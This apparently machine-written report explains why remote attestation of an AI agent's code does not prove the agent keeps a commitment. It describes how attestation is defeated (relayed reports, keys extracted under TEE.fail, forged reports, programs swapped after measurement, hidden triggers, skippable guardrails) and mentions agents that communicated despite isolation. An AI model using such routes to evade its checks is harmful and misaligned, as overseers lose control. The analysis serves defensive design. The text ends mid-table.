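# Why attesting the code an agent runs does not guarantee it keeps a commitment

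## What attestation proves and what a commitment claims

In remote attestation, a computer gives a distant party signed evidence of the software loaded on it. Engineers developed it for machines that must deal with other machines they cannot inspect. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which sets out the vocabulary, gives the example of a bank's system that might refuse to transact with any system not known to be in a good state. The party that decides whether to act on the evidence is called the relying party.

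Researchers have since proposed the same procedure for AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a language model, that make payments, book services or negotiate on behalf of a person or organisation (the agent's principal). People who deal with an agent often want to rely on a commitment, meaning a promise about future actions that they take into account when choosing their own. If the agent can show which program it runs, and that program's text contains the promise, the other side seems to have more than the agent's word to rely on. How much more depends on the gap between the attestation, which covers a program on a machine at a certain moment, and the commitment, which covers everything that happens until the promise expires.

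### How a machine shows what it has loaded

Attestation of this kind relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's operator and can sign statements about the program. The isolation is meant to hold even against the operating system, which can normally see and change whatever runs on it. Most phones contain a TEE (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*), and server processors from Intel and AMD now have them too. Nvidia added a comparable mode to its AI chips in 2024. It slows an 8-billion-parameter language model by less than 7 percent, so running a model under this protection is practical.

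The procedure has five steps.

1. The operator starts the agent's program, and the processor loads its code and settings into the TEE.
2. The processor computes a hash of what it has loaded. A hash is a short string derived from the whole of the input: change one character of the code and a different string comes out, and nobody can feasibly write a second program that yields the same one. This hash is the measurement.
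3. The TEE puts the measurement into a document, the attestation report, and signs it with a key that the hardware protects. The report also has room for data that the program chooses, and for a random number from the relying party, which shows that the report is fresh.
4. The relying party checks the signature against a chain of certificates that leads back to the chip's maker, or to a cloud company such as Amazon that runs its own TEE platform. A valid signature means that a genuine TEE produced the report and that nobody has altered it since.
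5. The relying party computes the hash of the published source code for itself and compares it with the measurement. If the two match, the program in the TEE is the one whose text everybody can read.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built such a system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and chats on its owner's behalf. The attested program was a guardrail, a filter on what the agent may say or do, and it placed a hash of each question and answer in the report. To test the system, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a byte of the report in a hundred, and the agent's answer in another hundred, and verification detected every change. Producing a report took about a tenth of a second and checking one took five milliseconds, but running everything inside the TEE slowed the agent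 and its filters by 25 to 38 percent.

Attestation works as intended, with acceptable overhead. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) explains that if every check passes, the relying party has grounds to believe that the remote machine started the approved program inside real TEE hardware. Bicakci proposes attestation for an agency that scores grant applications with a language model, and warns that it cannot show that the scores are fair or correct.

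### Why an agent would want to attest

An honest agent looks the same from outside as a dishonest one, which is a problem only for the honest agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when others believe its maker will follow through, and notes that credible commitments matter most where trust is needed but hard to get. Between firms, the usual remedy is a contract. A company that breaks one may have to pay compensation, which gives it a reason to keep it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) observes that the law does not generally treat an AI agent as a person who must answer for a breach. The firm behind the agent may still be liable, but compensation cannot undo every harm, and a legal duty gives the agent itself no reason to keep its commitment.

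*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists other ways to make a promise credible, including reputation, handing the decision to a trusted third party, and hardware. Attestation is a hardware method. It suits dealings between strangers because the relying party needs no history with the agent and no shared auditor. It also lets the developer keep part of the agent private, such as its instructions, while proving that a published filter ran. Jin and colleagues expect honest developers to gain most, because they can win users by proving they have the safety measures that anyone can claim to have.

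TRUSTe, which later became TrustARC, sold websites a seal that vouched for their privacy policies, often without checking those policies. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cites evidence that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. An attestation report is far better evidence than that seal, since its signature is hard to fake. But relying parties should still be careful, because buyers can misread even a sound certificate. Jin and colleagues say that developers should not advertise their proof as a proof of safety.

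### Program equilibrium, and the assumption inside it

The strongest theoretical reason to hope for more comes from a short game theory paper unrelated to chips. It starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets *a* if both cooperate and *d* if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *c* and the cooperator gets *b*, with *c* > *a* > *d* > *b*. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does, because *c* > *a* and *d* > *b*. Both players therefore defect and get *d*, though both would have preferred *a*.

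In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a computer program instead of choosing a move directly. The programs can read one another as text, and their outputs are the moves. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both then cooperate, and each player gets *a*. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most *d*. Since *d* is less than *a*, neither gains by switching, so cooperation is stable even in a game played only once, with no reputation and no court. Tennenholtz also extended the result beyond the prisoner's dilemma, showing that in any game played once, programs of this type can sustain every outcome that gives each player at least as much as the others could hold that player down to.

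Requiring identical text is brittle, because two honest programs that differ by a space would defect against each other. Later work loosened the requirement. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) discuss a program that cooperates only if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Despite the apparent circularity, two copies of this program do cooperate if the search limit is high enough. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) covers programs that simulate the opponent and cooperate if the simulated opponent does. With some small probability they skip the simulation and cooperate anyway, which prevents an endless chain of simulations inside simulations.

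All of these constructions assume that the program a player reads is the program that acts. Tennenholtz makes this assumption in passing, when he supposes that someone carries out the strategies the programs output. He adds that the computer running the programs need not be the authority that executes those strategies. The assumption holds within a game because the rules allow moves only from the submitted programs, but outside a game somebody has to ensure that it holds.

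Researchers know that the assumptions are demanding. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency, in which each program receives the other's exact code, "a strong descriptive assumption", since users of a deployed AI model may only be able to send it questions. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) mention that program equilibrium runs into difficulty when players can modify their code after inspection. They add that a software agent that promises to forget information could keep a hidden copy unless some technology prevents it. Attestation goes a long way towards meeting the reading half of the assumption, because it lets a stranger know which text to read. The acting half is a separate matter, as an example involving money shows.

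### The joint fund

Firms A and B each put 5,000 into a joint fund for buying supplies. A's agent operates the fund. A commits that for 30 days the fund will pay only suppliers on an agreed list. If A keeps this commitment, each firm gains 1,000. If A breaks it, A takes B's 5,000.

| What happens | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| B stays out | 0 | 0 |
| B pays in and A keeps the promise | 1,000 | 1,000 |
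| B pays in and A breaks the promise | 5,000 | −5,000 |

If we ignore courts and reputation, once B's money is in the fund, A gains 5,000 by breaking the promise and 1,000 by keeping it. B can see this and stays out, so both firms lose a profit they could have had. The prisoner's dilemma has the same problem, but this case is simpler because only A faces a temptation.

Tennenholtz's idea would solve this problem. Let B adopt the rule "pay in if A has submitted a program that pays only listed suppliers, and otherwise stay out". A then gets 1,000 by submitting such a program and nothing by submitting any other, so A submits one and B pays in. Attestation seems to let B check which program A has submitted. A publishes the program, P, runs it in a TEE and sends B the attestation report. B hashes the source, finds that everything matches, and has to decide whether to pay in.

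### From the report to the promise

It helps to write down what B wants to be true. Call any payment out of the fund during the 30 days a covered action if someone or something makes it with authority that A holds, whether properly or not. Let *X* be the set of all covered actions and *L* the agreed list. The commitment is then:

for every *x* in *X*, the payee of *x* is on *L*.

An equivalent wording is that *X* contains no payment to anyone outside *L*. The report instead supports the claim that program P was loaded in this TEE at this time. That claim concerns one program, one place and one moment, and even this depends on what the measurement included. If the program also signs its results, B learns that a given output came from running P on a given input, but this covers only a single run. Allen and colleagues make the general point that an AI model's identity does not by itself establish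 that the model is trustworthy.

Suppose B has read P's source, found the line that rejects any payee outside *L*, verified the report and paid in. On day 12, all 10,000 goes to an account not on *L*.

A's finance director may have logged in to the bank's website and sent the money manually. In that case, P ran correctly that day, but the payment did not pass through it. The agent could also have made the payment through a web browser, if the browser had a saved login and P's check covered only the agent's payment tool.

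Or A may have kept another instance of the agent on an ordinary server, with the same bank password but with the check deleted. The report B received covers only the instance in the TEE.

The payment may also have gone through P. If P accepts corrections to the supplier list by email, as a practical program might, somebody could have sent it a convincing one on day 12. P would then have checked the payee against the amended list and paid.

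On day 12 the report in B's files is still true under every one of these stories. To get from the report to the commitment, B needs three further premises, one to exclude each story:

1. Every covered action passes through the attested program. Security engineers call this complete mediation. There must be no route around the program, either for the agent or for its principal.
2. No unattested copy can act. That means no other running instance of the agent, and no other agent belonging to A, can move the fund's money.
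3. No future input leads the program to defect, that is, to make a payment that breaks the promise. An input that would do so is a trigger.

Together with the report these are enough, provided the TEE goes on protecting P while it runs. Take any covered action. Nobody and nothing made it except through the attested program, and no input makes that program pay an unlisted account, so the payee is on *L*. Remove one premise and the matching story from day 12 becomes possible again. (Complete mediation, read widely enough, already rules out payments by copies, since those also bypass the attested program. The two deserve separate treatment because B must look in different places: at the fund's account and the agent's connections for routes, and for copies at software that could be running anywhere.)

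These gaps are realistic. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can copy them and run many instances at once, and that only a tie to particular hardware can enforce uniqueness. It also notes that the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential for what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. Jin and colleagues measured a similar gap in their own system. Verification caught all the tampering, but one of the untampered filters, Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54 percent of the unsafe content in their test.

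People have tried for years to extend attestation beyond code. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes proposals to attest higher-level properties of a program, or its behaviour while it runs, and adds its own design, AEGIS, for AI agents on shared supercomputers. AEGIS attests whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from the job it has permission to do. This would help B by providing evidence of the program's conduct as well as its identity. But it covers only the actions that a monitor observed. It would not cover the finance director's payment unless the monitor also watched the bank account, and it cannot cover anything that has not happened yet.

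Ciliberto and colleagues want commitments that an agent cannot break. They use attestation only to let the parties identify the software that enforces their contract. Whether the agent keeps its commitment depends on what that software does with each action and on preventing the agent from bypassing it.

### Proving that something does not exist

Each of the three premises denies that something exists: a route around the program, a copy, or a trigger. A single example refutes such a claim, but failing to find one does not prove it. If B finds one forgotten password that moves the fund's money, complete mediation is false, however many other passwords turned out to be harmless. If B searches fifty of A's servers and finds no second agent, B has established only that there was none on those servers when B looked.

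Observation can prove a negative if the list of places where the thing could be is complete, nobody can add to it later, and B checks every item. Suppose the bank confirms that exactly four logins can pay money out of the fund and that it will create no others for 30 days. If B examines all four and finds that the attested program controls each one, B has shown, as firmly as B trusts the bank, that no login outside the program's control can pay. If B examines only three, B has not ruled out that A could pay through the fourth.

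The commitment itself becomes provable in this way, but too late for B, who had to decide on day 0. On day 31 the bank's statement is a complete list of payments out of the fund, and B can check each one. A good record partway through is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a firm that means to take the money has good reason to pay listed suppliers correctly until it does.

An agent's inputs are harder to check than its logins. An agent that reads email for 30 days may receive any text, so testing it on ten thousand messages covers only those messages. If A wrote the program, B's tests also aren't a fair sample, since A could have built in a trigger that B would never think to try. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* says it may be difficult to give useful bounds on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint, and concludes that a certificate should contain only claims somebody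 can feasibly know.

Reasoning about a program can sometimes prove what testing cannot. Suppose P is forty lines long, its only payment instruction sits behind a comparison with a fixed list, and nothing in the program can change that list. A reader can then show, without trying any inputs, that none of the infinitely many possible ones leads to an unlisted payment. Nobody knows how to do this for a large language model. Allen and colleagues write that even someone who holds the weights has no generally effective way to detect a backdoor (hidden behaviour that someone planted during training).

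B can also try to change the facts so that there is less to prove. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) argues that a commitment device's guarantees must hold in the real world, and gives two ways to achieve this: build integrity in with cryptographic tools, or monitor the parties and penalise defection. A penalty discourages defection but leaves all three premises unproven. Cryptography can address the premises themselves. If the bank accepts only instructions authorised with a single key, the question of which payment routes exist becomes the question of who holds that key, and a copy of the agent without the key cannot pay anyone. Such arrangements still leave the list of messages the agent may receive open-ended, unless the part of the program that approves payments ignores those messages.

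## Reading an attestation report: what was measured, and when

B reads A's attestation report to find out whether P is running and whether B will be dealing with P. Chip makers lay out their reports differently, but B relies mainly on five fields and has to compare each with something it obtained elsewhere. A report that passes every comparison can still mislead B. In the simplest case, it describes a machine that has nothing to do with the fund.

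### Who produces the report and who checks it

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the standards document that supplied the bank example at the start of this report, also divides attestation into roles. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks that evidence against a policy and issues a result, which the relying party uses to make a decision. Two other roles supply what the verifier needs for its comparisons. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches that the device can be trusted to measure software and sign the measurements. A reference value provider states which values a good machine should report.

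One party can hold several roles. In the joint fund, A's server is the attester and B is the relying party, but B can also act as the verifier by computing the expected hash from P's source. If B leaves the checking to a specialist instead, it doesn't have to learn each chip maker's format, but it sees only a signed verdict and has to trust the policy behind it. Microsoft runs such a service for its Azure cloud. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, which builds on TEEs, calls that service a black box whose signature customers have to trust.

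It also matters whether the attester or the relying party gets the result from the verifier. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester gets the result and shows it to relying parties. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and sends it to a verifier itself. The background-check model suits B better, because in the passport model A could choose the verifier, or keep a favourable result and show it later.

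### The five fields

| Field | What B compares it with | What a mismatch means |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The hash B computes from P's published source | The TEE loaded something other than P, or B built P differently |
| Program-chosen data | The hash of whatever P's source puts there, such as an answer or a public key | The answer or connection in front of B is not the one P recorded |
| Hardware and firmware version | The maker's current list of versions with known flaws | The chip may be genuine, but somebody could use a published flaw against P |
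| Signature chain | The maker's root certificate and its current list of revoked keys | Somebody forged or altered the report, or the maker no longer trusts the key |
| Nonce (the random number that shows freshness) | The number B has just sent | The report answers an older request, or somebody else's |

To compute the expected hash itself, B must build P's source into exactly the same bytes that A loaded, which is difficult because many build tools produce slightly different bytes each time. If B can't reproduce the build, it has to take the hash from somebody else. The Ritual employee's post describes this problem at Google. Google publishes the firmware that starts its protected virtual machines and signs the firmware's measurements, but it does not publish the source code, and outsiders cannot repeat the build. A customer can therefore confirm that a machine started Google's firmware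 but cannot audit what that firmware does.

The measurement may also cover less than B expects, or something else. On Azure, according to the same post, the measurement in Intel's report covers a layer of Microsoft's software beneath the customer's program. The measurements of the customer's own system come separately, through a virtual security chip that Microsoft's layer manages. B would need both sets of measurements and an understanding of how Azure links them.

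The program-chosen data has no fixed meaning. The hardware signs whatever bytes the program supplies without checking them. B can interpret them only by reading P's source, and only after the measurement has shown that P wrote them, since a different program could put the same bytes there for any reason.

B should accept only an exact match for the measurement. The version field allows some judgement, because B might accept any firmware at or above a minimum version. Setting that minimum is part of B's policy, and a verifier that B hires may set it lower than B would.

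### Content that arrives after the measurement

A TEE measures a program when loading it. The measurement doesn't cover anything the program reads afterwards, unless the program hashes it and adds the hash to the report. Jin and colleagues' system, Proof-of-Guardrail, relies on this gap to keep the developer's agent private.

The TEE measures a wrapper containing a small Linux system, the supporting software, the guardrail and a start-up script. The script isolates the network, starts the proxies through which traffic must pass, and launches a local server that the agent must use for every language model call. The developer's private agent is then loaded, after the TEE has measured the wrapper. The local server intercepts the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs and applies the guardrail to them. When a user wants proof, the wrapper hashes the question together with the response, and the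 TEE signs a report containing that hash and the measurement.

A user who checks the report learns that this response to this question passed through this guardrail. The report does not identify the agent, so the developer could load a different one tomorrow and the measurement would be the same.

This is safe only if whatever is loaded later cannot interfere with the wrapper. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent able to run commands inside the enclave (their name for the protected area) might bypass the guardrail. They suggest letting developers add only prompts and other text that cannot execute. The joint fund has a simpler version of the same weakness. If P reads the supplier list from a file after start-up, the measurement is the same whether the file contains the agreed suppliers or an account belonging to A. A could write the list into P's source, or P could hash the list and include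 the hash in the program-chosen data, where B can compare it with the hash of its own copy.

Verification caught every change in the tampering tests, each through a different field. The measurement revealed the altered guardrail code, the signature revealed the altered report, and the hash revealed the altered response. All three tests altered something that a field covers, and none involved the harder case of a hostile agent loaded after the measurement.

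Hashing too little can also weaken the proof. In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, a user asks whether to put 20,000 dollars of savings into a new crypto token, and the agent advises against it and attests its answer. This version hashes only the response, so someone who later sees the answer and the report can confirm that the guardrail handled those words, but not what the user had asked. Hashing the question too would fix this. It would also help with freshness, because a report that covers an unpredictable question cannot be older than the question.

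Running the system in a TEE added 34 percent to response times on average. The machine cost 18.5 times as much to rent, $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, mainly because the enclave has to hold the whole system in memory. Over the 30 days of the joint fund, the rent would be about $138 instead of $7. If the fund is also in dollars, A can easily afford this out of the 1,000 it gains by keeping its promise.

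The proof shows that a filter ran, but the filter, Llama Guard 3, was mediocre, with an F1 score of 0.56 on unsafe content. F1 combines the share of a filter's warnings that are correct (here 59 percent) with the share of unsafe content it catches (54 percent), and a perfect filter scores 1. Deliberate evasion is a worse problem than the filter's errors. Users must be able to read the guardrail's code, so a dishonest developer can read it too, and can practise on a private copy until something harmful gets through. Jin and colleagues warn against treating their proof as a proof of safety, and give the example of a financial news agent that shows a valid proof alongside false advice.

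### Models that run somewhere else

In the same experiments, no language model ran inside the enclave. The agent used GPT-5.1 through an outside service, and the guardrail wrapper sent text to a hosted copy of Llama Guard 3 and acted on the reply. The measurement therefore covers the code that calls the models, but not the models themselves. If a service replaced its model with a cheaper one, every field in the report would still match.

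Jin and colleagues point out that the wrapper can check the service's certificate to confirm that it reached the genuine provider, but the user must still decide whether to trust that provider. Whether B needs to trust it depends on what P uses the model for. If P compares each payee with a fixed list and uses the model only to draft emails, it doesn't matter to B who hosts the model. If P uses the model to check whether a new bank account belongs to a listed supplier, B is relying on a company that A's report does not cover.

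Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, try to close this gap by including the model in the attestation. Their system, Omega, runs agents on an AMD server processor and the model on an Nvidia chip, both in protected modes. Omega measures the underlying software, the agent's code, the model's weights, any adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model) and the policy that limits what the agent may do. It also measures each user's input and the result.

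In Omega, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6, the agent 1.6, and each input and output about a fifth of a second. Most of these parts stay the same from one request to the next, so Omega measures them once and then measures only what is new, a method called differential attestation. Excluding measurement time, each step of an agent's task took 7 percent longer than on ordinary virtual machines and 36 percent longer than in containers, a lighter form of isolation.

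Omega's report shows what shaped an agent's output much better than Proof-of-Guardrail's does, but it is still only a list of components and their hashes. B must know the correct hash for each one. That is possible for the model in these tests, Llama 3.1 8B, because anyone can download its weights. If a model's owner keeps the weights secret, B has to accept the hash the owner supplies. Bodea and colleagues also assume that a component that passes the check will keep behaving as measured, and do not try to defend against later compromise. That is a large assumption for a language model, because its weights can be exactly as expected while its behaviour on an untested input is unknown.

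The researchers also tested the prototype without the processor's privilege levels, which are meant to keep agents away from the software that supervises them, and without the measured start-up sequence. They estimate that the missing isolation would slow tasks by at most 0.03 percent. That slowdown looks acceptable, but nobody has yet shown the full design running.

### How old the measurement is

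The nonce protects against one kind of stale evidence. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, explains how an attacker can exploit a protocol that has no nonce. The attacker requests a report while the machine is clean, saves it, infects the machine, and then submits the saved report at the next check. If B sends a new random number each time and accepts only reports that contain it, B will reject the saved report.

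A nonce shows only that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues note that a machine may have collected the values long before signing them, for example at start-up. If A started P on day 0 and B asks for a report on day 12, B can receive a twelve-day-old measurement signed seconds ago. The machine's state can also change immediately after it produces the report. Birkholz and colleagues treat this as unavoidable and say a relying party can only narrow the gap to one it is willing to accept.

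Security engineers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. In *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2020) studied it on small embedded devices such as sensors, where each attestation rereads the program memory. Suppose a city checks its energy sensors once per billing cycle. An attacker can install software that reports false readings, leave it running for most of the cycle, and restore the original just before the check, so the sensor passes every time. The attacker doesn't even need to know the schedule, because the malicious software can erase itself when it detects an attestation request.

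Their remedy, RATA, adds a small piece of hardware that logs when the program memory last changed. The device's software cannot alter this log, and the report covers it. The verifier can then tell how long the program has been unchanged, which exposes an attacker who restored the original program yesterday. RATA covers only past changes, and De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues say that attestation detects changes but does not prevent future ones.

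A server with a TEE is somewhat better than the sensor, because the processor stops the operator from rewriting P while it runs. But P may load new code itself, if its source allows it. A can also stop P at any time and start another program, and B would still have a genuine report about P, which is no longer running. If B asked for a new report every hour, that would limit how long the switch could go unnoticed, but it would not protect the money, since A could empty the account with one payment.

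### Which machine the report describes

Suppose A runs P honestly on one server and a different program, Q, on another. B connects to Q, believing it is P, and sends a nonce. Q passes the nonce to the first server, collects a genuine report and forwards it to B. The report contains P's measurement, a valid signature and the nonce B just sent, so B trusts Q.

Birkholz and colleagues accordingly require a secure link between evidence and the environment it describes, so that nobody can pass off evidence from a more trustworthy machine. The usual way to make the link is with a key:

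1. P creates a pair of keys inside the TEE and never lets the private one out.
2. P puts a hash of the public key into the program-chosen data, so the TEE's signature covers it.
3. B checks that the other end of its connection holds the matching private key.

Q can still forward P's report, but it cannot complete the connection because it lacks the private key. Omega uses a similar scheme, in which the report contains the user's nonce, a hash of the Nvidia chip's own report and a hash of the public key that the two sides use to agree on encryption. Bodea and colleagues verified with an automated prover that a user who completes the procedure shares a secret key with a valid Omega instance and that an attacker on the network cannot learn it. They assumed that the hardware's attestation works.

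Such a key also helps with the timing problem. If P keeps the private key only in the TEE's memory, the key disappears when A stops P. Whatever A starts next has to present a new key with a new report, and B will notice the change. This holds only if P's code never saves or exports the key, so B has to check the source for this.

For the joint fund, the important connection is the one to the bank, because the payment instructions go there. Even an excellent link between B and P shows only who is answering B's questions, not who is spending the money, unless the bank accepts only instructions made with a key that the report covers.

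### Whether to trust the chip

Everything so far assumes that only a genuine TEE can use the maker's signing keys. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that this is false for anyone with physical access to the machine. Using equipment costing under 1,000 dollars, the researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel servers with "UpToDate" status, which means they had passed Intel's own checks as fully patched. Anyone with such a key can sign a report with any contents. A could run Q on an unprotected computer and send B a report with P's measurement, B's nonce and Q's public key, and all five comparisons would succeed.

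The attacks affected more than Intel's reports. The researchers passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI workloads with no protection, by presenting a report from an Nvidia chip in a different computer as their own. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted a private key from software inside a protected virtual machine. Extracting such a key threatens the method of binding a connection, which depends on P keeping its key secret.

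Neither processor maker plans to fix the weakness in current chips. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations because the product is not meant to resist physical attacks. Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025), which shares its name with the research, also treats physical attacks as out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. The version field therefore does not help identify vulnerable machines, because even fully updated ones are vulnerable.

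The researchers had set up a public bot that used a genuine key to produce fake reports. Intel updated its revocation lists so that these reports should now fail, but warned that the sample checking tool supplied with the bot still accepts them because it uses a saved copy of the old list. B should therefore fetch the current list for every check. Even then, revocation only works against keys that Intel knows someone has extracted, and a firm that extracts a key from its own server has no reason to tell anyone.

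The makers' position is reasonable for the customer they have in mind, who rents a machine in a guarded data centre and trusts the guards. It does not suit B if A owns the server, because A then has physical access to the machine and is also the party B wants protection from. If the sums are in dollars, the equipment costs less than a fifth of what A would gain by taking B's 5,000.

B's best response is to find out where the machine is, which an ordinary report may not show. The Ritual employee's post explains that an Intel report from Google's cloud contains nothing that ties the processor to Google's premises. The employee could run Google's published firmware in a basement and get a report that looks the same. Only Amazon, however, can sign Amazon's reports. Proof-of-Guardrail ran on Amazon's platform, so its users depend on Amazon's honesty but need not worry about what a developer might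 do to the hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators of TEE networks now check where machines are, or accept only particular processors known to be in secure places. Intel has published a scheme in which a data centre signs a statement that it controls a given processor, although the post says the tools for it have not yet shipped.

A secure building does not protect B from the people who run the machines inside it. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, a software-only attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. It gives a malicious cloud host full access to the memory of protected virtual machines on AMD's server processors and lets the host forge attestation reports. The researchers say it works every time. If the host were working with A, A's report could come from a well-guarded data centre and still be false. Makers can often fix flaws of this kind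 with an update, unlike the flaw behind TEE.fail, so B should at least refuse any machine whose firmware is older than the fix.

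## Checking whether the agent can act outside the attested program

Suppose every comparison succeeds, the server is in a building B trusts, and P is at the other end of B's connection. B now has good evidence that a program which refuses unlisted payees is running. But B has checked only P, and the money may be able to leave the fund without passing through P. To rule that out, B needs complete mediation, which security engineers developed more than fifty years ago for shared computers.

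### Three demands on a program that checks

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same machine. The danger was a user with a legitimate account who programmed the computer to get round its own controls. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, which compares each attempt to reach data, a program or a device with what the user may do. He made three demands of any working version:

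- It must always be invoked. No program is exempt, not even the operating system.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that somebody can alter guarantees nothing.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test, so that they can show it is correct.

Operating systems at the time fell well short. They had more than 100,000 instructions, which Anderson thought made them virtually impossible to validate. Most also suspended memory protection for their own code, so an attacker who took control of that code escaped the checks altogether.

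*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes among its design principles complete mediation, which requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized. The rule covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. P might check every payment for 29 days and still miss one that goes out while an engineer is restoring the server from a backup. Saltzer and Schroeder are also wary of saving time by remembering earlier approvals. If P approves a supplier once and never checks again, it will keep paying that supplier after the two firms have removed it from the list.

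They also explain that gaps of this kind last so long because people doing their ordinary work don't try improper paths, so nobody notices them. For example, the fund could pay its suppliers correctly for a month without anyone noticing that the finance director's login had worked the whole time.

### Why the measurement cannot settle it

Attestation helps with two of Anderson's requirements. The TEE makes P hard to tamper with, as long as the chip is sound, and B can use the measurement to identify which source code to analyse. Attestation does much less to ensure that the check is always invoked, which Anderson also requires.

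B cannot learn from the report whether the bank takes payment instructions only from P or also from A's finance director. The bank's list of authorised users is not part of any program that A loads, so no measurement of A's server will cover it. B can learn more about routes inside the TEE if the measured software includes an operating system and network rules that force the agent's traffic through the check, as the wrapper in Jin and colleagues' system did. B can then read those too and look for a way around the check.

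Even inside one machine, an agent can load a check without being forced to use it. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, points out that many guardrail products are libraries that the agent's own process loads and calls. The agent has the same privileges as the library, so it can skip the check or change it. Even if an attestation report proved that A had loaded such a library, B would not know whether the agent ever called it.

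### Listing every route

B therefore has to look at the arrangement around P. The work has four steps.

1. List the effects that the commitment covers. B should describe them as changes in the world ("money leaves the fund") and not as things the agent does ("the agent calls the payment tool"), because the second wording leaves out the finance director.
2. List every route to each effect. The list should include passwords and keys other than P's, background processes such as scheduled jobs, and people acting by hand.
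3. Mark each route as checked, blocked or open. On a checked route, nothing takes effect until P has approved it. A blocked route doesn't work, and A cannot restore it alone. Every other route is open, including any that B is unsure about.
4. Try the routes from the agent's own environment, and try them again after any change to the system.

For the second step, B should start at the bank and work backwards. The bank has to know whose instructions it accepts, whereas a list of the agent's tools includes only what A's engineers remember to put on it. B must also ask who can change whom the bank accepts instructions from. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the problem with a user called O'Hara and a file. One must ask whether O'Hara can open the file, whether O'Hara can change the list of people who can open it, whether O'Hara can change who controls that list, and so on. A finance director who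 has no right to make payments, but can appoint somebody who has, can cause a payment in two steps. B can stop following the chain when it reaches somebody B is willing to trust, such as the bank or B itself.

Counting doubtful routes as open follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, that a system should refuse access unless there is a reason to grant it. A network rule that lets the agent reach only P is safer than one that blocks known banking sites. If A's engineers make a mistake in the first rule, something useful stops working and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in the second lets through a connection that probably nobody notices.

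The tests in the fourth step must use the agent's own account, credentials and network connection, since an engineer's laptop may face different restrictions. One harmless test is to try to pay one unit of money to an unlisted account that B holds. If the money arrives, the route is open. If it doesn't, B should check whether a payment to a listed supplier succeeds under the same conditions, because the bank's system may have been down. Isolation also needs testing. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported that agents in a July 2026 OpenAI test had communicated with one another although they were supposed to be isolated.

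Testing cannot find a route that is missing from the list, and nothing B does inside the agent's environment will reveal what the finance director can do from a phone, so B depends on the bank for both.

Here is how the joint fund might look after a first pass.

| Route out of the fund | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's payment tool | Checked | The tool sends each payment to P, which compares the payee with the list |
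| Payment card | Blocked | The bank confirms that it has issued no card and will issue none without B's consent |
| Browser on the agent's server | Open | The browser holds a saved bank login |
| Payment scheduled before day 0 | Open | The bank will carry it out without asking P |
| Finance director's login | Open | The director can pay by hand from any computer |
| Password reset by telephone | Open | Anyone who satisfies the bank's questions gets a working login |

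B should not pay in yet. Deleting the saved login from the browser would achieve little, because A could type it in again. Confining the agent so that it can reach only P would close the browser route but not the director's. The browser, the director and the telephone reset are all routes around P because the bank accepts a password as well as P's instructions. If the bank stopped accepting passwords for payments, all three would close. The scheduled payment would remain, so B must also ask the bank to list and cancel any orders it already holds.

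### A count of 59 paths

Few developers publish a list like this for a real system. Son did, for a system built around the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for how agents call tools. To avoid the weakness of libraries, Son put the check in the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system that Son also wrote. The kernel is the most privileged part of an operating system, and the agent cannot reach the check there. Agents run in a sandbox and can affect the rest of the machine only through functions that the kernel provides.

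A gateway in the kernel is a program that sits between the agent and its tools. For each call, it checks the format, the agent's level of trust, how often the agent has called, and whether the text contains known attack phrases. A language model then judges whether the call is dangerous, and fixed rules determine the final decision. If the language model is unavailable, the gateway refuses every call.

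The first version of the paper claimed that all 123 paths from agent to system were mediated. For the July 2026 revision, Son rebuilt the program that counts the paths. It found 59 paths, and the gateway mediated 43 of them. Son withdrew the earlier claim.

| Kind of path | Total | Mediated | Read-only | Reaches no protected resource | Not yet checked |
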